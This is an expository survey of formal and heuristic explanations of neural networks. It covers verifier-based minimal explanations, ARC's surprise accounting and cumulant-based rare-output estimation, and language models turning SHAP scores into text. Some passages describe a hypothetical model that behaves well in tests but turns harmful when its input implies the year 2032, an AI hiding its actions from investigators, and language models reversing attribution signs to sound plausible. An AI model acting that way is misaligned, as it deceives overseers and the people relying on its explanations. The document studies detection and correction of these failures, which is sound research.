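The effect is just as strong on images. Bassan and colleagues tried several ranges on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. The average explanation had 59 pixels at a range of 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. On a grey scale from 0 to 1, a range of 0.01 is less than three of the usual 256 levels. The 153 pixels are therefore guaranteed to be enough only if the others barely change, and they might not be enough if the rest of the picture were black.

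### Freeing one input at a time

A verifier can find a minimal set as follows:

1. Fix every input at its original value.
2. Let the next input vary within the region, together with all the inputs freed so far, and ask the verifier whether the decision can change.
3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the input free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the input for good.
4. After the last input, the ones still fixed are the explanation.

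One pass is enough. If we couldn't free an input earlier, we can't free it later, because by then at least as many other inputs vary.

On the example network with a range of 0.5, the verifier proves that x1 can vary. When x2 varies as well, the verifier finds a refusal at x2 = 0.5, so x2 stays fixed.

A weak verifier makes the explanation larger. When only x1 varies, interval bounds put y between 1 and 3, which isn't enough to free x1, so the explanation would contain both inputs. It would still be sufficient, but not minimal. The same can happen when a complete verifier runs out of time, which is a serious limit because a picture with 784 pixels needs up to 784 proofs.

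### The order of the search

The order in which we try the inputs makes no difference at (2, 1), which has only one minimal set, but it matters at (1, 2), where y is 3. Suppose each input can move by up to 1. If only one varies, y never falls below 2. If both vary, they can reach (0, 1), where y is 1 and we refuse. So whichever input we try first becomes free, and the other must stay fixed.

The order can also change the size of the explanation. In the three-input example, if we free the first input first, we have to fix the other two. If we start with the second input, we end up fixing only the first.

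VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett introduced in 2023, orders the inputs by sensitivity. It changes each input separately, measures how much the predicted class's score changes, and tries to free the least sensitive inputs first. Bassan and colleagues use the same kind of order because these inputs are the most likely to pass the verifier's check, which should leave a smaller explanation. This is the most direct use of a sensitivity result to seed an explanation. Misleading sensitivities can lead to a larger or different explanation, but they can't make the guarantee false.

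A later version, VeriX+, measures sensitivity over the whole range of each input. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), VeriX+ lets one input vary and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It puts inputs with a high bound first because varying them can't lower the score much. De Palma and colleagues instead bound the predicted class's margin over the other classes, since the margin determines whether the decision changes.

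They compared the orders on networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The table gives the average number of fixed pixels over 100 images. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photographs, which here have 1,024 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10.

| Order | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94 | 852 | 311 |
| VeriX+ | 77 | 290 | 223 |
| Margin, interval bounds | 83 | 287 | 221 |
| Margin, α-CROWN bounds | 102 | 287 | 204 |

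Replacing the VeriX order with the VeriX+ order removes two thirds of the pixels from the explanations on GTSRB. Bounding the margin instead of the score makes much less difference, and on MNIST it makes the explanations larger.

Any sensible order seems better than the original pixel order. In a test by Bassan and colleagues on MNIST, going through the pixels in their original order left 231 fixed on average, compared with 176 for an order based on Shapley values and 153 for one based on sensitivity. These counts varied between images, with standard deviations of about 136 to 161 pixels.

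Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation should reveal. The objection isn't decisive, because the explanation's guarantee doesn't depend on the order. But when several minimal sets exist, the order determines which one the reader sees.

### Faster searches

Bassan and colleagues save time by running most of the proofs on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly within the region and add an interval that covers the resulting error. The smaller network returns a range that always contains the original output, so anything proved for it also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample changes the decision there too, the input stays fixed. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged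 neurons and tries again. The smaller network starts with 10% of the original number of neurons, and each retry adds another 10%.

This reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. For a small convolutional network on GTSRB, it fell from 6.5 to 2.8 hours. With a 100-second limit on MNIST, the usual search still had 409 pixels fixed, compared with 204 for the new one.

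FaVeX, the method of De Palma and colleagues, first tries to free inputs in large batches, halving a batch when the proof fails, and later tries them one at a time. It also reuses work between proofs. Each proof can start from the ReLU cases already split in the previous one. The search for a counterexample starts from the input that came closest to changing the decision last time and varies only the newly freed input. On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 hidden neurons, FaVeX took 14 seconds to find explanations averaging 204 pixels, compared with 198 seconds for the batch search of VeriX+.

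The results are less encouraging on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, which earlier researchers had trained to be robust. With a limit of 60 seconds per proof, the ordinary definition gave explanations of 452 pixels on MNIST, after about four hours per image, and 731 on CIFAR-10, after about seven. The search found no counterexamples. Every fixed pixel was included because the verifier ran out of time, so it is unknown whether any of them were necessary.

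De Palma and colleagues therefore propose separating the fixed inputs into those with a counterexample and those where the verifier timed out. Later checks also let the second group vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On MNIST, this took an average of 74 minutes and gave 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 where the verifier timed out. On CIFAR-10, it took 109 minutes and gave 467 and 266. Each average covers only three images.

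A counterexample in this sense is weaker evidence that a pixel matters, because the unknown inputs vary at the same time. In a small example from De Palma and colleagues, under the ordinary definition the verifier proves that one input can vary, but under the new definition the same input counts as decisive because an unknown input varies with it.

### Freeing inputs in batches

FAME doesn't need a fixed order. It uses linear relaxation to calculate how much of the margin each input could use up. Testing each input separately and freeing all those that pass can fail, as at (1, 2), where each input passes alone but the two together can change the decision.

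For a range of 1 at (1, 2), linear relaxation gives the bound

y ≥ 0.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 − 0.75.

At the original input the bound is 2.5, a margin of 1 above the threshold of 1.5. Varying x1 can lower the bound by 0.75, and varying x2 can lower it by 1.25. Only x1 stays within the margin, so we free it and fix x2. With many inputs, FAME keeps freeing the input that uses the smallest share of the margin, then recalculates the bounds for the remaining ones. To tighten the bounds, it also limits how many further inputs may vary at once. Finally, it tests the remaining inputs individually.

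These shares are a kind of sensitivity, so FAME still uses sensitivity to choose what to free. But here the values come from proven bounds and change as the search proceeds.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared VeriX+ with a combination that runs FAME first and then uses VeriX+ to finish the search. They used a range of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
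|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 inputs, 14 s | 224 inputs, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 inputs, 57 s | 114 inputs, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 inputs, 56 s | 333 inputs, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 inputs, 185 s | 322 inputs, 138 s |

FAME's explanations were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The time savings are more convincing. On the convolutional GTSRB network, FAME alone reduced the explanation to 322 inputs in 7 seconds, and VeriX+ then spent over two minutes without removing any more. The team also reports what it believes are the first explanations of this kind for a residual network on CIFAR-10.

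### Guarding against one particular mistake

Some mistakes matter more than others. In an example from *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than confusing it with a "no passing" sign, even if the network is closer to making the second mistake.

In ViTaX, the user names the class to guard against. The program ranks the inputs by the size of the derivative of that class's score, largest first. It then finds the largest number of top-ranked inputs that can vary together without the named class overtaking the original one. Each check halves the search range, so 784 inputs need about ten checks.

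The explanation is the set of inputs that may vary, whereas a sufficient explanation lists the inputs that must stay fixed. A wider range of variation therefore makes the set smaller. On the worked network, with refusal as the named class, the set contains both inputs at a range of 0.2 and neither at 0.5. At 0.5, x2 ranks first and varying it can already cause a refusal, so the program never finds that x1 could vary safely.

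On MNIST, ViTaX returned 121 inputs in 12 seconds, while VeriX returned 472 in 700 seconds. On GTSRB, ViTaX returned 31 in 47 seconds and VeriX 765 in 1,536 seconds. On a residual network with 693,802 parameters, ViTaX took about a minute per image, and its sets averaged 421 inputs at a range of 0.10 and 91 at 0.22.

The times show the benefit of asking a narrower question with fewer checks. The set sizes aren't comparable between the two methods, although the paper counts a smaller set as better for both. A small ViTaX set can mean that the decision is fragile or that the verifier is weak. On a smaller MNIST network, the exact solver returned 130 inputs, while an approximate solver returned 111 because it could prove less.

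### Two related methods

Rate-distortion explanations replace the worst case with an average. MacDonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, look for a small set of inputs that keeps the output nearly unchanged when the other inputs are random. The distortion is, up to a constant factor, the average squared change in the output. It equals

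(original output − mean output)² + variance of the output,

so moment matching supplies everything the calculation needs.

Finding the smallest set with an acceptable distortion is NP-hard even to approximate well. Each input therefore gets a weight between 0 (random) and 1 (fixed), and an optimiser minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the total weight. Here the propagated mean and variance directly determine the explanation, and no verifier corrects mistakes such as a missing covariance.

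Suppose that, when not fixed, x1 is 0 or 2 and x2 is 0.5 or 1.5, each with equal probability. Fixing x2 at 1 gives outputs of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the distortion is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Fixing x1 at 2 gives outputs of 1 or 3 and a distortion of 1. If we accept a distortion of 0.5, the explanation is x2. But with only x2 fixed, we would still refuse the application half the time, so a small average change in the output doesn't guarantee the same decision.

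*Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVA, which uses verified bounds to score regions of an image. EVA first bounds how far another class could overtake the original one when every pixel varies. It then fixes the pixels in one region and recalculates the bound. The region's score is how much fixing it lowers the bound.

When both inputs of the worked network vary with a range of 0.5, the lowest y is 1. Fixing x2 raises it to 2 and fixing x1 doesn't change it, so with exact bounds x2 scores 1 and x1 scores 0. With a range of 2, the lowest y is −2. Fixing x2 raises it to 1 and fixing x1 still doesn't change it, so the scores are 3 and 0. But we now have to fix both inputs to guarantee the approval, and EVA misses x1 because it fixes only one region at a time.

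On large networks, EVA estimates the range of values at an intermediate layer by sampling and calculates bounds only from that layer onward, so the result is no longer fully proven. Boumazouza and colleagues criticise such combinations of formal and statistical methods because the explanation often loses its mathematical properties.

### Does a proof explain the decision?

A sufficient explanation guarantees the decision without giving a reason for it. It can show that fixing x2 = 1 preserves the approval under small changes in x1, but not that a higher x2 raises the output, or that x1 has no effect here because h1 and h2 cancel. An applicant who wants to know what counted in their favour learns only that the approval survives those changes if x2 stays at 1.

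A robustness guarantee can leave nothing to explain. At a range of 0.2, we approve every input in the region, so the minimal explanation is empty. The more robust a decision is, the less there is to explain. Boumazouza and colleagues acknowledge that no valid explanation exists in this case and exclude robust images from their averages.

Proponents reply that the usual alternatives don't reliably provide even the guarantee. Bassan and colleagues tested Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient sets by sampling. On each of the three image collections, at most 25% of their sets were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 none of the SIS sets were. This is a good reason to check such sets before relying on them. However, both methods are designed to find sets that work with high probability, a weaker requirement than working in the worst case.

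They also argue that verified explanations match human intuition. On GTSRB, 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay inside the box people had drawn around the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. But a network can use the right part of the picture for the wrong reason. Results that differ from intuition may be more informative. In one traffic sign, the program could free the red circle around the edge even with the smallest network, so the circle did not need to stay fixed to protect the decision from changes of that size.

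The researchers recognise that these explanations can be too large. De Palma and colleagues describe one, covering a large part of an MNIST digit, as too large to be meaningful. They suggest looking first at the pixels with a counterexample, which in that picture pointed to a recognisable change in the digit. Bassan and colleagues instead let the user watch the explanation shrink as the network grows, and stop early. Both proposals make a large set of pixels easier to read, but the user still doesn't learn what the remaining pixels contribute.

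A harder problem is that there can be several minimal sets. At (1, 2), "x1 is enough" and "x2 is enough" are both true, and a reader who sees only one may think the other input is irrelevant. Boumazouza and colleagues treat size as the only way to compare formal explanations, since the verifier already guarantees their correctness. Here both sets have one input, so size can't decide between them. Running the search again in a different order would at least show that more than one answer exists.

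All these systems explain a class or a predicted number. For networks that return a number, they require the output to stay within a stated distance of its original value, and we could apply the same requirement to an uncertainty estimate. At (0, 1), the worked network and the rule y = 2·x2 disagree, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose each input can move by up to 0.5, and we want to know which inputs to fix so that the standard deviation stays at 0.25 or more. Fixing either input is enough, but if both vary they can reach (0.5, 0.5), where the disagreement disappears. A proof can therefore establish that the uncertainty will persist, but the applicant would not learn from it that the missing entry for x1 caused the uncertainty.

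## Is a calculation of the output's distribution itself an explanation?

Unlike a verifier's proof, moment matching provides no guarantees for most networks. But every step follows from the weights, so the calculation shows how the network turns a spread of inputs into a spread of outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping powerful AI systems aligned with human intent, proposes treating such calculations as explanations.

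Under this proposal, an explanation of a network is a formal description that an algorithm can use to estimate a property of the network's outputs without sampling. The property that matters most to ARC is the probability of a catastrophic output. Moment matching with the full covariance, which ARC calls covariance propagation, is a simple way to make such an estimate. If a network has structure that the covariance doesn't capture, describing that structure should correct the estimate.

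We already made one such correction when we included the covariance between h1 and h2, which changed the estimated share of refusals from 40% to 34%. The covariance exists because both units use x1 and x2, so in ARC's sense these shared inputs are part of the explanation for the 34%.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls such an argument a heuristic explanation. Such an explanation treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated until someone points out a relation. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, which remains the best guess unless someone finds a pattern. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation always leaves its conclusion open to revision.

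The estimate can be wildly wrong until someone finds the important structure. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids. A grid must satisfy 27 rules, one for each row, column and 3 by 3 box. If we fill the cells at random and treat the rules as independent, we expect 0.00003 valid grids. If we start from grids whose boxes are already correct and treat the other 18 rules as independent, we expect about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so even the second estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, and we couldn't tell that from the calculation alone.

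ARC accepts this risk because it considers proofs unworkable for large networks. This view is based partly on research it supported, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then proved lower limits on its accuracy. Checking every input gives the tightest limit but makes the proof very long, while the shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure are shorter for the same limit, which supports the idea that a shorter proof explains more.

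But shorter proofs also gave looser limits. A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of the network, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformer that approximates these interactions instead of bounding them, and its estimate was much closer to the true accuracy. The proven limits, however, stay true whatever anyone later discovers about the network.

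### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting is ARC's method for comparing heuristic explanations of the same behaviour. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself (how many things had to work out for no apparent reason) to the surprise that remains once we know the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Two halves process the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

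| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss. An OR gate returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output to 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and reduces the total surprise by about as much. Its value becomes clear only with the last pattern, which pairs every AND gate in one half with an OR gate in the other. Together, the patterns show that one half always returns the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE.

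ARC knows there is nothing more to find because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating a copy. The final explanation is a proof, but a good heuristic explanation need not be one. The method also applies to facts a network has memorised, for which a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), ARC's vice-president of research, admits that it was hard to see why an explanation needed to meet formal criteria like this one. ARC now judges an explanation by what it lets us calculate.

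### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) presents the newer standard, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a network's average output, a "mechanistic" algorithm given a suitable explanation can estimate it at least as well in about the same time.

More exactly, the principle requires an explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of the number of weights. For any tolerance ε, the algorithm may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε² times the output's variance. Sampling achieves the same error in the same time. For example, if ε = 0.1, the algorithm must be at least as accurate as sampling with 100 runs and take about as long.

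This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second, random input that changes the question. The algorithm must do well on average over these questions, and a short explanation cannot contain all the answers.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic algorithm never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0. We test 100 inputs and the network returns 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed ones and keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. If the network always returns 1, this estimate is badly wrong, but ARC believes that in that case there is a short explanation of why the network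 does so, and the algorithm needs to be given that explanation.

The potential benefit is greatest for rare events. In another of ARC's examples, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the conditions separately takes about three million. But the calculation is only valid if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the explanation would understate the risk by a factor of a trillion.

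An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. In a second version of the principle, another algorithm follows training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. This version is much more relevant to real networks but harder to believe without evidence.

### What cumulants add

The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which ARC published in May. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain chain of layers like the network in the worked example. In the paper, every layer has n neurons, the weights are random Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to calculate the mean output of a particular network from its weights.

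The method extends covariance propagation with cumulants, which describe a distribution in more detail as their order increases. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants of a Gaussian are zero, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The third cumulant of a single variable is its average cubed deviation from the mean. For h2, with the Gaussian noise used earlier, it is about 0.56, and it is positive because ReLU cuts off the lower tail.

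We don't need this number to find the mean and variance of y, because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2. But suppose the next layer contained the unit ReLU(h2 − 3). Its true mean is 0.016. Replacing h2 with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance gives 0.008, half the true value. Adding the first correction for the third cumulant gives 0.019, which removes about two thirds of the error.

Cumulant propagation applies such corrections throughout the network:

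1. Choose the highest order K to track. At the start, every input has variance 1 and all other cumulants are zero.
2. At each weighted sum, calculate the new cumulants exactly from the old ones. For second-order cumulants, this is the formula WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, write the function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs, and combine its coefficients with the incoming cumulants. The result is an infinite sum, so keep only the first terms. The covariance series from Wright and colleagues is the special case without higher-order cumulants.
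4. At the output, return the mean.

Cutting off the sum works well for pairs of different neurons. In a random network of large width n, their covariance is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256, and each later term has another factor of this size. A neuron's variance does not shrink with the width, so cutting off the sum for a neuron paired with itself would leave an error that remains as the width grows. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

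Kuang and Lin replaced the covariance series with exact formulas, but Wu and colleagues conclude that exact covariances between different neurons would hardly improve the mean squared error in wide random networks. The calculation still has to include these covariances, but it can leave out the later terms of their series. This conclusion also depends on correlations being weak. Kuang and Lin's test networks had only three inputs, so two first-layer neurons typically had a correlation of about 0.58, and exact formulas are likely to matter more in such networks.

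### Accuracy for a given amount of computation

For a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, so doubling the width halves the error for K = 1 and divides it by eight for K = 3. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling and the basic version of cumulant propagation both take time proportional to n²/ε². The fastest version, which stores the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form, takes time proportional to n/ε².

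The proof is about the average over random weights. It assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The advantage over sampling applies only when ε² is at most on the order of 1/n². Depth also makes the problem harder. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error relative to the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers.

The tests used ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, with about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. At 256 neurons per layer, and for the same number of arithmetic operations, the compressed versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they became worse than sampling when K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling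 by a factor of only 1 to 10.

These figures count operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the programs often took longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy, because nobody had seriously tried to optimise them.

The results for rare events are more striking. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its argument is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is a probability. With K = 3, cumulant propagation took about as many operations as running 5,695 samples. That many samples are nearly useless for estimating probabilities far below 1 in 5,695, but cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million. Relative error matters here because, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out, always guessing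 zero gives a tiny squared error when an event is rare enough.

### Rare outputs of language models

The calculations did less well in ARC's earlier experiments, which used small language models. The aim was to detect a model that behaves normally in tests but not in some rare situation. Hilton imagines one that becomes harmful when its input convincingly suggests that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a document that is convincing enough. But if they randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, some of the resulting documents might be, and a good estimate of the probability of harm would be above zero.

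Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested simpler events on transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters. Each input was a sequence of independently drawn tokens, and the event was that a particular token, such as "tree", received the model's highest score. They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

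Their best method based on the model's internals is quadratic logit decomposition. It runs the model on sampled inputs and splits the last hidden layer's activity into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs give a million combinations. A sorting step avoids checking each one. The method assumes the two parts are independent, much like the assumption about the three conditions.

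The main competitor was importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the token and gives each one less weight to compensate. An input made 1,000 times more common, for example, counts a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton used gradients to decide which inputs to favour.

Both versions of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat ordinary sampling and a fitted Gaussian. The Gaussian described the bulk of the distribution but missed its tails. These results don't show whether calculations that use the whole network could do better. An audience member asked why ARC's method counted as looking inside the model. Hilton replied that the split was in the last hidden layer and that the methods he hoped for would use the earlier layers far more.

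After these experiments, ARC returned to simpler problems. It first estimated the probability that every output of a random one-layer ReLU network is positive, then moved to the deeper random networks in the May 2026 paper. Gabriel Wu's thesis reports that using this kind of estimate to train small classifiers directly for accuracy often worked better than using the usual training objective.

### Untrained networks, and deep ones

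ARC's result is for networks with random weights, and the obvious objection is that people use trained ones. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the remaining task is to update the explanation after each training step. But training can make particular higher-order cumulants large, and cumulant propagation drops most of them. ARC doesn't expect the method to work even for a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights have been trained.

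Wu and colleagues found some early evidence of the problem. Since the estimates have derivatives, they could use them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the trained network's weights were no longer random.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, says that current ones "break down as the depth grows". One entrant in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, reported a score 4.2 times better than sampling. That method, which skye_nygaard (2026) describes in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, runs every network on the same fixed set of points. The points, like those of the unscented transform,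 don't depend on the weights, so the method explains nothing about a particular network. The second phase uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closes on 17 October 2026 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*), so the contest hasn't yet shown which approach is best.

### Can trained structure be described compactly?

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every surprising behaviour of a computation has an explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He argues that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the phenomena they discovered by hand, so a search by gradient descent might explain what gradient descent has found. He still gives this bet less than even odds, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most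 ambitious goals in time at about 10%. But the record of mathematics covers phenomena simple enough for a person to discover, so it may be weak evidence about networks with trillions of weights.

 

A short description is also not always useful. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, but computing the weights from these means repeating the training. The account suggests that a series of longer descriptions that run faster might serve as the explanation.

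Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. If a network's weights could hide their structure in the same way, nobody could recover an explanation from the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to record the structure during training. According to the same account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into a better estimate, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

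Another gap is that no formula describes real inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot, so the input distribution has to be learned from examples. ARC considers sampling acceptable for this purpose because nobody has optimised the world to deceive us, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good. ARC has spent little time on the details.

### An explanation that nobody can read

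ARC accepts that its explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for them. They don't meet the definition used so far, under which an explanation is an account from which a person can understand why the network gave its output.

A reader asked Christiano, in the comments on his post, what such an explanation of a chess program would look like. He replied that it would never include an explicit statement that the program isn't trying to win. But if we used it to estimate the probability of a win, the estimate would be lower in games where the program wasn't trying, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying effective. Similarly, we could estimate how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something badly wrong. He acknowledged that this fails if an AI system can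 hide its actions even from the investigation.

In the worked example, we refuse 34% of the applications when both inputs to the network are noisy. If we knew that x1 was exactly 2, we would refuse 31%, and if we knew that x2 was exactly 1, only 7%. A person can understand from these three numbers that the noise in x2 causes most of the refusals, without reading the calculation.

This is a reasonable defence as long as we know what to ask. Another commenter objected that we can't learn from the weights which differences in behaviour matter to people, since that depends on what someone wanted and on the circumstances. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the choice of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the programme. An unreadable explanation could therefore help overseers answer precise questions about known dangers, but it would help them much less in noticing a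 danger nobody had thought to ask about.

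## Can sensitivities be turned into an explanation in words?

Few loan applicants would know what to do with a Shapley score of 0.5. Several research groups therefore pass attribution scores to a language model and ask it to write the explanation. The scores act as a seed because they determine which inputs the text has to mention and what it should say about each one. The usual procedure has five steps:

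1. Calculate an attribution score for every input.
2. Select the inputs with the largest scores, often only three or four.
3. Give a language model their names, values, signs and ranks, with a description of the task.
4. Ask it for a short text.
5. Compare the text with the scores and correct any mismatch.

### A text for the worked network

Suppose that x1 is the number of loans an applicant has had before and x2 is the number of years in their current job. At (2, 1) the network returns 2 and we approve the application. Measured from the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley scores are 1.5 for the job and 0.5 for the loans. A language model that receives these numbers might write:

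> We approved your application with a score of 2. Your year in your current job counted most in your favour, and your two earlier loans also helped. The loans show that you repay what you borrow. Without them you would have scored 1.5, just enough for approval.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| We approved the application with a score of 2 | The network's output |
| The year in the job counted most in its favour | The scores (rank 1, positive) |
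| The two earlier loans also helped | The scores (rank 2, positive) |
| The loans show that the applicant repays | The writer added this |
| Without the loans, the score would be 1.5 | The writer added this, and it is false |

The last statement is wrong because it subtracts the Shapley score of x1 (2 − 0.5 = 1.5) to get the output without the loans. That score is an average over both orders of adding the inputs. The network actually returns 1 at (0, 1), so we would refuse the application without the loans.

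### Correcting the text

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates the fifth step. A language model writes the text, then rereads it and lists the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each input. An ordinary program compares this list with the table of SHAP scores. The model then gets a list of the errors and revises the text, usually up to twice. If our text had said that the earlier loans counted against the applicant, the model's list would contain a minus where the table has a plus, and the program would report an error.

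The researchers tested the system on 100 predictions about exam results, credit, diabetes, strokes and football awards. The predictions came from random forests (groups of decision trees), but the check uses only the scores, so it would work the same way for a neural network. Each text described four inputs. They generated four sets of starting texts and kept the worst set, to leave more room for improvement.

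About 30 of the 100 starting texts contained at least one error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model, that number fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Among the 400 descriptions of inputs, the number of wrong ranks fell from 38 to 4, wrong signs from 17 to 0 and wrong values from 4 to 1.

The table shows how many texts still had reported errors after two revisions. In the first column of results, the writer was told only which inputs had errors. In the second, it also got instructions for correcting them. In the third, another step also suggested style improvements.

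| Language model | Errors only | With instructions | With style advice as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

Style advice cancelled out most of the improvement, and with Mistral Medium 3.1 it left more errors than at the start. For example, some of the advice was to group all the favourable inputs together, which makes the text flow better but changes the ranks.

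These counts depend on how well the language models read the texts. He and Martens reviewed the texts with reported errors and found that many were arguably correct. In a longer test with up to nine revisions, 27 error reports remained across the five models, and 23 of them were reading mistakes. Words such as "slightly" and "minor" often caused these mistakes because they don't show which of two inputs matters more. When five models voted on each reading, the best result improved from 3 remaining texts to 1.

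They didn't review the texts that passed, so the true number of errors could be higher than 3. No wrong text passed in an earlier validation by other researchers, but that test used a different language model to read the texts.

### Reversed signs and invented causes

Some errors follow a pattern in which the language model's explanation fits common sense but contradicts the SHAP table. For one student, the table showed that a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing an exam, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. Such errors are particularly harmful because they hide the cases where a classifier has learned something strange, which are the cases a reader most needs to see.

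The check can catch a reversed sign because the correct sign is in the table, but correction sometimes fails. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one text still contradicted a counterintuitive score after two revisions, even with explicit instructions. The style advice sometimes recommended a reversed sign because it sounded more plausible.

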